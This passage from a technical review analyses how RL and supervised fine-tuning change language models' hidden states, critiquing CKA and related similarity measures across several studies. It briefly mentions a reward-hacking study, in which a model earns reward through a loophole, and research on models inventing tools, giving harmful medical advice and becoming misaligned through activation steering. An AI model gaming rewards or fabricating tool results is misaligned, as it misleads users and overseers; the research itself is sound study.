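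Sparsity also does not reliably distinguish RL from SFT. Nguyen and colleagues report that 69.5% of weights were unchanged in one SFT model, more than in two of their four RL models. The size of the updates is therefore a safer explanation for the small drift than the selection of a special group of weights.

The third explanation, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that RL remains in a "lazy" regime, where a network learns almost as if it were a linear model. For a small enough change in the weights θ, one can predict the new next-token scores z from the slope at the starting point θ₀:

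$$z_{\text{linear}}(x)=z_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

They put the actual weight changes of publicly available models into this formula and compared its predictions with those of the trained models. A KL divergence near zero between the two means the linear prediction was accurate.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained checkpoint | Training | KL divergence from linear prediction | Weights unchanged |
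|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | 0.052 | 79.3% |

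The linear formula is much more accurate for RL than for SFT, including for two models trained from the same Qwen3-8B-Base. It clearly fails for SFT, but its success for RL is harder to judge because the table omits the divergence between each RL checkpoint and its starting checkpoint. If that divergence was also about 0.05, predicting no change would have worked equally well. The same problem affects the finding that the linear model's token probabilities correlate strongly with the RL checkpoint's, since both may resemble the starting checkpoint's.

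Nguyen and colleagues support the explanation with a measurement on 256 examples. For each pair of examples, they calculated how much a weight update that helps with one would affect the other. These relationships hardly changed during RL, as lazy training theory predicts, and changed much more during SFT. This test avoids the missing-baseline problem, but they ran it on only one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

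The linear prediction began to fail when the same model was trained only on hard problems, and for 2,048 steps instead of 512. The model solved more of the problems that its starting checkpoint had never solved in 128 attempts, but lost the ability to solve some easier ones. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the axes changed most in a prolonged run. High similarity after a short run may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when RL teaches a model something it could hardly do before.

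### Differences between the RL and SFT runs

The comparisons with SFT also involve very different training data. The changes from DeepSeek's distillation reflect a new training method, a new style of reasoning and a large amount of training. Runwal and colleagues compare RL with mid-training on about 27 billion tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues matched accuracy but still used answers from DeepSeek-R1 for the mathematics SFT and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

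Further experiments suggest that the answers a model trains on matter more than whether the training is RL or SFT. An SFT model trained on answers from an RL-trained model had the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. In the image-classification experiment, SFT on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the starting model's own predictions forgot even less than RL. If hidden states behave similarly, SFT on answers close to the model's own should preserve them about as well as RL does.

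A fairer test would compare hidden states after RL and SFT runs that changed the model's outputs by the same amount. If the similarity scores still differed, the training method would be the likely cause. None of the five studies does this. In their experiments, RL usually changed hidden states much less than SFT did, but the results can't yet separate the effect of RL from the effects of the training data and of how much the model's outputs changed.

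## Layers and inputs where similarity falls

Most of the RL scores so far were averages over layers or the lowest value at any layer. Plotting similarity against layer depth shows where two checkpoints begin to differ and whether they differ more on some texts than on others. Similarity usually falls towards the output. *The Reasoning Trap* reports a much larger fall in the early and middle layers when a model trained with RL on school mathematics is given requests to use tools.

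### How to read a similarity curve

Each point on the curve compares hidden states, and a hidden state is a running total. Let h be the starting checkpoint's hidden state, h′ the RL checkpoint's, and Δ everything that a layer adds. Then

$$h'_\ell-h_\ell=(h'_{\ell-1}-h_{\ell-1})+(\Delta'_\ell-\Delta_\ell)$$

The first bracket is the difference in layer ℓ's input, and the second is the difference in what the layer adds. The second can be large even if RL didn't change the layer's weights, because its input has changed. A low similarity score at layer 20 therefore doesn't mean that RL changed that layer's weights. A researcher could check by feeding the same hidden states into both versions of the layer and comparing the outputs.

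Differences inherited from earlier layers tend to build up with depth, but similarity can also rise again. If later layers add a lot of content that both checkpoints share, the difference becomes a smaller part of the total representation.

The last layers can also be expected to differ because they prepare the next-token scores, and training works by changing those scores. If RL makes a model check its work where it used to give a final answer, the last hidden state will normally differ at that token, while the early layers can represent the text as before. Runwal and colleagues link changes in output to changes in the final layer for Granite. After mid-training, its final-layer similarity score fell most on mathematics questions, and the median answer grew from 124 tokens to 2,196.

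Part of a fall in CKA in the last layers may come from the measurement. Massive activations can keep CKA near 1, but they fade near the end of a model, and CKA may then start to reflect changes that were already present in earlier layers. Recalculating CKA at each layer without the dimensions that have the largest activations would show whether the fall begins earlier.

### Why change grows with depth

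Training might also update the later layers more because they are closest to the output, where the error signal starts. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this explanation with 226 fine-tuning runs on nine models of 110 to 350 million parameters, and another 14 runs on six larger models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but they included a state-space model and a recurrent network. The training objectives ranged from next-token prediction to contrastive learning.

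For each run, Billa averaged the hidden states over the tokens of 290 texts and compared them before and after training at seven depths, using both Procrustes distance and linear CKA. A straight line fitted to the seven values has a positive slope if change increases towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training settings and close to zero in the other. Some of those settings favoured change in the later layers by design, with lower learning rates or frozen weights in the early ones, but the pattern also held when every layer had the same learning rate.

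Billa then removed the difference in update size by rescaling each layer's update, after every training step, to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights. The slope remained clearly positive in 12 of 20 combinations of model and objective, although it should have disappeared if larger updates were the whole explanation. The table shows the slopes of Procrustes distance for next-token prediction.

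| Model | Ordinary training | Equal-sized updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In GPT-2 and OPT, each layer's attention block feeds its feed-forward block, while in CodeGen and Pythia the two blocks run in parallel. Billa suggests that this design matters in small models. But when updates were rescaled to equal size, the slope for Pythia-1.4B was 0.265, so the distinction doesn't seem to hold in larger models. In the GPT-style models, the slope mostly disappeared for contrastive objectives, possibly because the rescaling amplified early-layer updates that were largely noise.

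In eight of the nine main models, the slope also tended to be steeper when the new objective's gradients at the last layer differed more from those of pre-training. The model's design affected how concentrated the change was. The last layer accounted for 98% of the total CKA change in GPT-2 but only 41% in BERT-base. Massive activations may have exaggerated this difference, for the reason given above.

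None of these runs used RL or instruction tuning. A small experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on arithmetic problems gives some evidence about RL. It comes from a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards through a loophole instead of doing the task, but the model compared here was trained with a correct checker. Its accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 69% to 84%. The weights changed by about 0.03%, and by almost the same proportion in every layer. Yet when the checkpoints from before and after training were given the same correct solutions, the relative difference between their hidden states grew steadily with depth, from near zero at the embedding to about 0.25 at the last layer.

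To test whether any weight change of that size would have had the same effect, the researcher added random noise to the starting checkpoint, scaled to match RL's change in each weight matrix. In the deep layers, the noise moved the hidden states about 100 times less than RL did, so the network's amplification of arbitrary disturbances does not fully explain the growth with depth. Because weight changes of the same size can have such different effects, a tiny weight change is poor evidence of a tiny change in the hidden states.

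Random noise is a weak baseline, though, because it spreads over all directions and only a small part of it acts on any given input. If a weight matrix has D input dimensions, a change concentrated on the direction of one input alters the output for that input about √D times as much as random noise of the same size. This model's hidden states have about 900 dimensions, so the factor is about 30 for a single matrix. SFT on similar text might well have a larger effect than random noise by a similar margin. GRPO with random rewards, or SFT with the same size of weight change, would better test whether the effect is particular to learning from rewards.

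A relative difference of 0.25 can be compatible with the CKA scores above 0.999 that Runwal and colleagues found for Granite, whose weights also changed by about 0.03%. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, and RL adds a perpendicular change a quarter as large, linear CKA falls only to 0.998. The change in the arithmetic model was quite concentrated, with a single direction accounting for 40–50% of it in the early and middle layers. Runwal and colleagues also averaged over questions, whereas the arithmetic comparison used solutions, where RL's effect is likely to be larger. The arithmetic experiment covers one small model, one task and one training run.

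### Tool requests after training on mathematics

*The Reasoning Trap* examines whether training a language model to reason makes it invent nonexistent tools or make up tool results more often. A model can call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing a request in a set format that other software carries out.

The benchmark covers 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the first test, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests is to admit that the necessary tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting checkpoint, already failed 34.8% of the first test and 54.7% of the second.

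The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose, and so did its failure rates on both tool tests, although the paper shows these only in a graph. CKA between the trained model and the starting checkpoint stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests.

The paper calls this fall a "representation collapse" and suggests that RL on mathematics harmed the model's handling of tools as a side effect. In machine learning, collapse usually means that hidden states crowd together or lose dimensions. A low CKA score shows only that the hidden states for these inputs are now arranged differently relative to one another. They could still be as spread out and occupy as many dimensions as before.

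An appendix covers a second RL run from the same starting checkpoint, this one on SynTool, a set of synthetic problems that require several tools. In this run, the model learned to reason before each tool call.

| | Run on GSM8K (main text) | Run on SynTool (appendix) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, mathematics inputs | Above 0.9 at every layer | Falls to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers |
| CKA, tool inputs | Below 0.75 in early and middle layers | Falls to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers |
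| Failure rate, no tools | Rises from 34.8% | Rises from 34.8% to 90.2% |
| Failure rate, irrelevant tool | Rises from 54.7% | Rises from 54.7% to 100% |

The appendix gives two descriptions of the second run's CKA curves that are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, CKA declines smoothly with depth for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs. In the next, it drops sharply in the first few layers.

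After training on SynTool, the model's representations of the two kinds of input changed by similar amounts, so those of its training domain were no better preserved. This differs from the main result, so only the GSM8K run supports the claim that RL protects the domain it trains on and disrupts tool use.

The size of the fall in CKA also doesn't match the size of the change in behaviour across the two runs. CKA on tool inputs stayed higher in the SynTool run, yet that run's failure rates rose almost to their maximum, so the GSM8K run's rates can't have risen much further. The comparison isn't exact, because the tool inputs were benchmark requests for one run and SynTool problems for the other. Running both trained models on the benchmark requests would make it fair.

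Other results in the paper suggest that a model can invent more tools without any change in its representations. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. With an irrelevant tool available, it failed 36.2% of the time with thinking off and 56.8% with thinking on. Both modes use the same weights, so CKA between them on any fixed text would be exactly 1, and the increase must come from the written reasoning alone.

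The researchers also repeated the SynTool run without the reasoning step. The failure rates rose to only 41.4% and 63.6%, compared with 90.2% and 100% with reasoning. The researchers conclude that learning to reason matters more than RL itself. But the model that reasoned also learned the task better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the two models differ in more than the reasoning step. A CKA curve for each model would show whether the early fall in similarity also depends on reasoning.

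A general loss of ability is a less likely cause. The SynTool model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced the failure rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, though the reward also fell, to 0.34. If CKA had been measured again at that point and had stayed low despite the improved behaviour, lower similarity would be a poor explanation for the invented tools.

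### Why other comparisons found scores near 1

A CKA below 0.75 is hard to square with the small changes after RL that Runwal and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues measured. *The Reasoning Trap* differs from these studies in several ways that could explain the gap:

- None of the others tested tool requests. These requests resemble one another in form, so small features count for more in the score than they would on varied text.
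- Runwal and colleagues used one averaged row per prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* doesn't specify what one row stands for or how many inputs it used.
- For the test with an irrelevant tool, the benchmark has one system prompt for reasoning models, which tells them to think first, and another for ordinary models. If the CKA comparison kept that difference, the two checkpoints read different text, and some of the fall has nothing to do with RL.
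- Runwal and colleagues trained with a very low learning rate. *The Reasoning Trap* gives neither the learning rate of its GSM8K run nor the size of the weight change.

Using too few inputs biases CKA upward, so it can't explain the drop. Delisle and Tan found that one direction dominates the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B even without the first token. If the same is true of the instruction-tuned version and RL left that direction alone, CKA with one row per token could not have fallen below 0.75 in those layers. So either the rows excluded the tokens whose massive activations produce this direction, as they would if each row were a prompt's last token, or RL changed the direction. Recomputing CKA without the largest dimensions would help tell these explanations apart.

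The experiment also compares the training domain with only one other domain, so it can't show whether the change was specific to tools or affected everything except mathematics. Scoring the GSM8K-trained model on neutral text, such as Wikipedia passages, would help settle this. A score near 1 would point to something particular about tool requests, while a low score would suggest that this RL run changed the model more than the others did.

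### Whether the layers that change most matter most

In *The Reasoning Trap*, CKA fell most in the early and middle layers, but correct and invented tool use were easiest to tell apart in later layers. Linear classifiers trained on the RL-trained model's activations did best on the residual stream from layer 20 onwards, at more than 14 percentage points above chance. The cause of the invented tool use could still lie in the early layers, because a small difference there could grow into the one that the classifiers detected later.

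In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Sen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

To find the parts that matter, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. They ran each input x alongside a corrupted version x′ with the key information masked, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

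$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\ a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big\rangle\Big|$$

The difference between the two activations measures how much corrupting u changes what reaches v, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to that change. Because the score is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked it by replacing the activations. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced task performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random ones.

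The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly related to causal importance. However, they compare importance with changes in attention patterns and report the CKA curves separately. Their method also finds what the fine-tuned model relies on now, which may include parts that the original model relied on just as much, so a layer can be essential to a task without having contributed to the improvement.

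Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful medical advice. Their paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, gives the most detail on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which after fine-tuning recommended urgent care less often for prompts that described emergencies. CKA between the original and fine-tuned checkpoints was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the layer-by-layer CKA curve was nearly identical for reworded prompts and for repeat runs with different random seeds. Swapping hidden states between the two checkpoints tests the change more directly than CKA does.

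They then replaced the harmful model's hidden state at that layer with the original model's as the harmful model wrote answers. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. The opposite swap lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Replacing the hidden state at the third layer had no significant effect. As a control, the researchers trained a "placebo" model on correct medical advice with the same settings, and its rate didn't change significantly.

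The most-changed layer did matter here, but a late swap was bound to have more effect than an early one. Replacing the hidden state near the end discards most of what the fine-tuned layers have computed for that token and leaves only two more layers to act on it. After a swap at the third layer, all the later fine-tuned layers can still reintroduce the harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the difference between the hidden states at that late depth carries the behaviour, but not that the difference arises there. Repeating the swap at every layer would show where the effect begins, and a CKA curve for the placebo model would show whether harmless medical training produces the same fall in similarity at late layers.

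In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of six to nine neighbouring layers from a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned one, without further training, and tested the resulting model on mathematics. They used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models, each with a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning model of the same design.

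They chose the block with a method from brain research. Within each model, they calculated CKA between every pair of measuring points, 11 in each layer, to see which parts of the model represent text in similar ways. They then used diffusion mapping to turn these scores into a position for each point along a single axis. After aligning the axes of the base and reasoning models, they chose the block of layers whose positions had moved most.

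Three simpler ways of choosing a block of the same width were also tested for comparison: taking the layers whose CKA with the rest of the model had changed most, the layers whose weights had changed most, or the layers in the middle of the model. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the six models, in percentage points. MATH-87 is a set of 87 problems from MATH-500.

| How they chose the block | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
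|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the axis | +3.2 | +4.2 | +5.1 |
| Change in CKA with the rest of the model | −0.6 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in weights | −3.2 | −4.6 | −1.1 |
| Middle of the model | −3.1 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

The block chosen by movement along the axis beat the block chosen by CKA change in all 18 combinations of model and test. Both rules start from the same CKA tables, so the tables contained useful information about where to look that the size of the change didn't capture. Neither rule uses CKA between the base and reasoning models, so the result isn't a direct test of similarity curves. The result also depends on the text used to choose the blocks. When Lee and colleagues used the harder AIME 2025 problems, the chosen block beat random blocks in only one of six models.

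A successful transplant also doesn't prove that the donor model depends on the transplanted layers. Lee and colleagues copied six layers from a medical model into the instruction-tuned model it came from, which raised accuracy on medical exam questions by 6.4 points. But when they replaced the same layers in the medical model with the instruction-tuned versions, its accuracy didn't fall. Evidently, the medical training had changed the other layers enough to maintain it.

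They also followed Olmo 3 7B through SFT on reasoning. The pattern of movement in layers 8–14 was 97% complete by step 12,000, but accuracy on the two AIME tests rose by another 13 to 18 points before training ended.

None of these studies isolates RL. The Qwen and Llama reasoning models came from distillation, and the Ministral ones went through SFT, RL and preference training. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer, with models that process images as well as text. The researchers froze one region of layers at a time during RL. Freezing the late layers removed much of the benefit, while freezing the early layers gave better results than ordinary RL, so the gains did not require updates to the early layers, at least in these models. The same method could test the explanation in *The Reasoning Trap*. Freezing the early and middle layers during the GSM8K run would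 keep their CKA at 1 on every input. If the model still invented more tools, the fall in CKA in those layers could not be the cause.

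## Why behaviour can change while the score stays near 1

In Runwal and colleagues' comparison, RL raised Nemotron-H's pass rate by 21 points while CKA stayed at or above 0.9993. These results are compatible because most similarity indices ignore some changes to hidden states and give little weight to small ones. Even a small change can affect which token a model chooses, and a long answer contains thousands of these choices.

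### A fixed addition that centring removes

Suppose RL adds the same vector v to every hidden state at some layer. In matrix form, with **1** for a column of N ones and a bar for the column means,

$$Y=X+\mathbf{1}v^{\top}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Y-\bar Y=X-\bar X$$

The centred matrices are identical, so linear CKA, SVCCA and centred Procrustes similarity are all exactly 1, however long v is. This follows from the formulas and holds for any model and any text.

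The model itself doesn't subtract the average over inputs. If v is added after the last layer, and we ignore the final normalisation, the next-token scores change from z to z + W_U v. Tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the direction of v then become more likely at every position in every text.

RL can achieve a lot with such additions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train only fixed vectors, which they added to the hidden states after one or more of its 28 layers. The table gives the measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, along with CKA values derived from the argument above.

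| What RL trained | Average accuracy | Centred CKA with the starting checkpoint, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting checkpoint) | 14.3% | 1 |
| One vector, after the last layer | 29.4% | Exactly 1 at every layer |
| One vector, after layer 14 | 40.0% | Exactly 1 up to and including layer 14 |
| One vector after every layer | 42.9% | Exactly 1 only at the first layer |
| All weights | 43.8% | Not fixed by the argument |

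A single vector added after the last layer doubled the model's accuracy and recovered about half of the gain from full RL, yet CKA would still be 1 at every layer. The vector mainly made the model more likely to start its answers with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt raised the starting checkpoint's accuracy by 10–11 points without any training.

The table probably overstates how much the model learned, because the model drew its tokens at random from its full distribution. The starting checkpoint scored 24.8% when it always took the most probable token instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector recovered only a modest part of the gain. The exact score of 1 also depends on reading the hidden states before the final normalisation. That step rescales each hidden state by its own size, so the added vector no longer shifts every token equally, and CKA can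 fall slightly below 1.

Additions in earlier layers don't stay constant either, because later layers change them differently for each token. Sinii and colleagues measured how closely each token's shift matched the average shift. In the Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.8 one layer after the addition and stayed above 0.3 in all later layers. Centring removes the average shift, so only the part that varies between tokens affects CKA.

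Fixed vectors can't always replace full RL. In an earlier experiment by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, 2025), training only fixed vectors gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same GSM8K score as full RL, 87.2%. But on competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 65.3% with fixed vectors, compared with 70.4% with full RL. Neither paper shows that ordinary RL, which can change every weight, works mainly by adding a fixed vector.

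The evidence that the average shift carries information is better for supervised fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the difference between each model's hidden states and its starting model's over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When they translated the averages into words, many related to the subject of the training, and adding the averages to the hidden states made the model write text resembling its training data. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tripled an average difference of this kind and added it to a starting model, which then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

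These traces may be less common after broader training, since mixing ordinary pre-training text into the narrow training data removed most of them. Still, a researcher who has both activation matrices can easily calculate the difference between their column means, and reporting its size next to CKA would show how much centring has removed.

### Why small changes hardly move the score

Now let the change differ between inputs. Write Y = X + E, where all three matrices are centred, and ε for the size of E relative to X. The RL checkpoint's Gram matrix is

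$$L=K+\big(XE^{\top}+EX^{\top}\big)+EE^{\top}$$

The term in brackets is proportional to E, and the last term to E squared. CKA is the cosine of the angle θ between K and L. For a small change, θ is at most roughly proportional to ε, and the cosine of a small angle is

$$\text{CKA}=\cos\theta\approx 1-\tfrac12\theta^2$$

The distance from 1 therefore shrinks at least as fast as ε². The next-token scores don't have this property. If a token's last hidden state changes by a small vector e, then

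$$z'-z\approx W_U\,J\,e$$

where J is the slope of the final normalisation at that hidden state. Halving the change halves its effect on the next-token scores but divides 1 − CKA by at least about four.

If E lies entirely in directions that the starting checkpoint doesn't use, the term in brackets is zero and 1 − CKA shrinks even faster, with the fourth power of ε. The table gives calculated values for two simple cases. In the first, X varies equally in all directions and E is unrelated noise spread over the same directions, which gives a CKA of 1/(1 + ε²). In the second, X varies along one direction and E along another, and the two are uncorrelated, which gives 1/√(1 + ε⁴).

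| Size of the change relative to X | CKA, change spread over all directions | CKA, change in one unused direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.962 | 0.9992 |
| 10% | 0.990 | 0.99995 |
| 5% | 0.9975 | 0.999997 |
| 2.5% | 0.9994 | 0.9999998 |

A CKA of 0.9993 corresponds to a change of about 2.6% in the first case and 19% in the second. Hidden states with massive activations, where a single direction can account for most of the variance, are closer to the second case.

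Converting scores to angles undoes the squaring, though not the additional loss in the second case.

| Comparison | Linear CKA | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, base and mid-trained | 0.41 | 66° |
| JustRL-1.5B and its starting checkpoint | 0.983 | 10.6° |
| The lower limit Runwal and colleagues quote for RL | 0.998 | 3.6° |
| Nemotron-H, mid-trained and RL | 0.9993 | 2.1° |

Mid-training changed Nemotron-H more than 800 times as much as RL did when measured by the score's distance from 1, but about 30 times as much when measured by angle. Using the angle also shrinks the gap between JustRL-1.5B and Nemotron-H's RL stage from a factor of 24 to a factor of 5. By angle, RL still looks like a much smaller change than mid-training, but not a negligible one. Rounding matters too, because a score shown as 1.00 on a heatmap could be anything above 0.995, which corresponds to an angle of up to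 5.7°.

These are angles between two tables of inner products, not between hidden states, and no particular angle marks the point where behaviour changes. A hidden state can move a long way in a direction that barely affects the next-token scores. But RL is unlikely to move it only in such directions, because it trains the model by changing token probabilities.

A small change in token scores matters more when the competing tokens have similar probabilities. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting checkpoint gives them 52% and 48%, their scores differ by 0.08, so a shift of 0.1 towards the less likely token reverses their order. If it gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, the difference is 6.9, and the same shift has almost no effect.

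The squaring also helps explain why k-NN overlap falls much further than CKA after RL. Distances between inputs change roughly in proportion to E, and so does the number of inputs that enter or leave a neighbour list. For small changes, the loss of overlap should therefore be roughly proportional to ε, while the loss of CKA is proportional to ε² or less.

### Small changes over a long answer

When a model generates an answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything that follows. Similarity comparisons on fixed text exclude this effect.

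A simple illustration shows how quickly small changes add up. Suppose RL changes 0.1% of a model's token choices, each independently of the others. The probability that a 2,000-token answer contains no changed choice is

$$0.999^{2000}\approx 0.135$$

If two checkpoints agreed on 99.9% of individual choices, about 86% of their answers would still differ somewhere. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent. Neither that assumption nor the 99.9% rate comes from a measurement of real models.

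Rounding errors, for example, can compound into large differences in a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. These settings change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. With 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero.

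In one of their examples, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another setting, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, varied by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in length. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a smaller experiment, compared two 16-bit number formats in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama and found identical outputs only 41% of the time.

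Rounding errors don't systematically favour correct answers, though, so over enough questions they should leave average accuracy about unchanged. RL rewards correct answers, so its small changes can push in a consistent direction. Compounding explains how a tiny change in hidden states can produce a different answer, but the changes must be systematic to produce a lasting rise in accuracy.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) measured how often RL changes a model's next-token probabilities. The team used two checkpoints trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with SimpleRL and one with DAPO, to answer AIME 2024 problems, then compared each checkpoint's probabilities with Qwen2.5-32B's at every token. The probabilities were nearly the same at over 98% of positions for the SimpleRL checkpoint and over 83% for the DAPO one. Even 2% of a 2,000-token answer is 40 positions, far more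 than in the illustration. But the formula above can't predict how many real answers change, because the differences were not spread evenly. They were largest near the beginning of answers and rose again towards the end.

The team then tested whether these few positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. They generated answers with one checkpoint but took the token from the other wherever the two checkpoints' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They also limited the number of swaps to find how many were needed to recover or erase the gain. The table gives the results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

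| RL checkpoint | Model writing the answer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Starting checkpoint | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL checkpoint | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Starting checkpoint | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RL checkpoint | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens were enough to recover or erase SimpleRL's entire gain. At positions where the two checkpoints' probabilities clearly differed, the RL checkpoint's top-ranked token was already among the starting checkpoint's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. RL mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible, and a small shift in token scores can be enough to do that. Both models had to run throughout, as with Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, so the experiment doesn't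 show that the starting checkpoint could have identified the right positions alone.

Changes at so few positions would barely affect CKA. Suppose hidden states change by 20% at 2% of tokens and not at all elsewhere. In the evenly spread case from the previous table, CKA with one row per token is 1/(1 + 0.02 × 0.2²), or 0.9992. Averaging the hidden states over each text would usually raise CKA further. So Tsatsos's finding that SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints had barely moved from their starting models is not evidence that their answers had barely changed.

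### Moving the score without changing the function

Conversely, the score can be low for two networks that do the same thing. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied how CKA changes when the representations of some inputs move and the rest stay still.

Take a centred activation matrix X and a subset S containing a fraction ρ of its inputs. Leave S in place and move every other input a distance c in the same direction. Davari and colleagues prove that, as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered matrix approaches

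$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\operatorname{mean}_{x\in S}(x)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where γ is the participation ratio of X. The reason is that the gap between the two groups eventually accounts for nearly everything in the altered Gram matrix. CKA then measures only how well the original arrangement matches that division.

The limit can be extremely low. If S is one input of typical size among 10,000 and the participation ratio is 50, the formula gives about 0.0007. After centring, moving the other 9,999 inputs is the same as moving that one input the opposite way, so a single extreme outlier can bring the score close to 0. The network may still work exactly as before, because the next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

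Davari and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 images and moved one class further from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but only when it was moved very far.

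They also retrained the classifier to produce any pattern they chose of CKA scores between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They made all the layers look alike, made them all look different, and drew a Christmas tree in the grid of scores. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. In the network whose layers they made look alike, retraining had moved part of one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

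Most of these results concern low scores without a loss of function, so they don't explain how behaviour can change at a CKA of 0.9993. If anything, they make such a score stronger evidence that RL didn't move a sizeable group of inputs far from the others, since that would normally have lowered CKA. The results are more relevant to *The Reasoning Trap*, where a shift in the representations of a few tool requests might have lowered CKA without causing the model to invent tools.

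A gap that both checkpoints share, such as the one that massive activations create, keeps CKA near 1 instead. Davari and colleagues also compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though the networks had very different image filters and their features were not equally useful for classification. But the early layers of an image network are still close to the raw image, which all three networks shared. The result may not carry over to a language model's middle layers, which are much further from the input.

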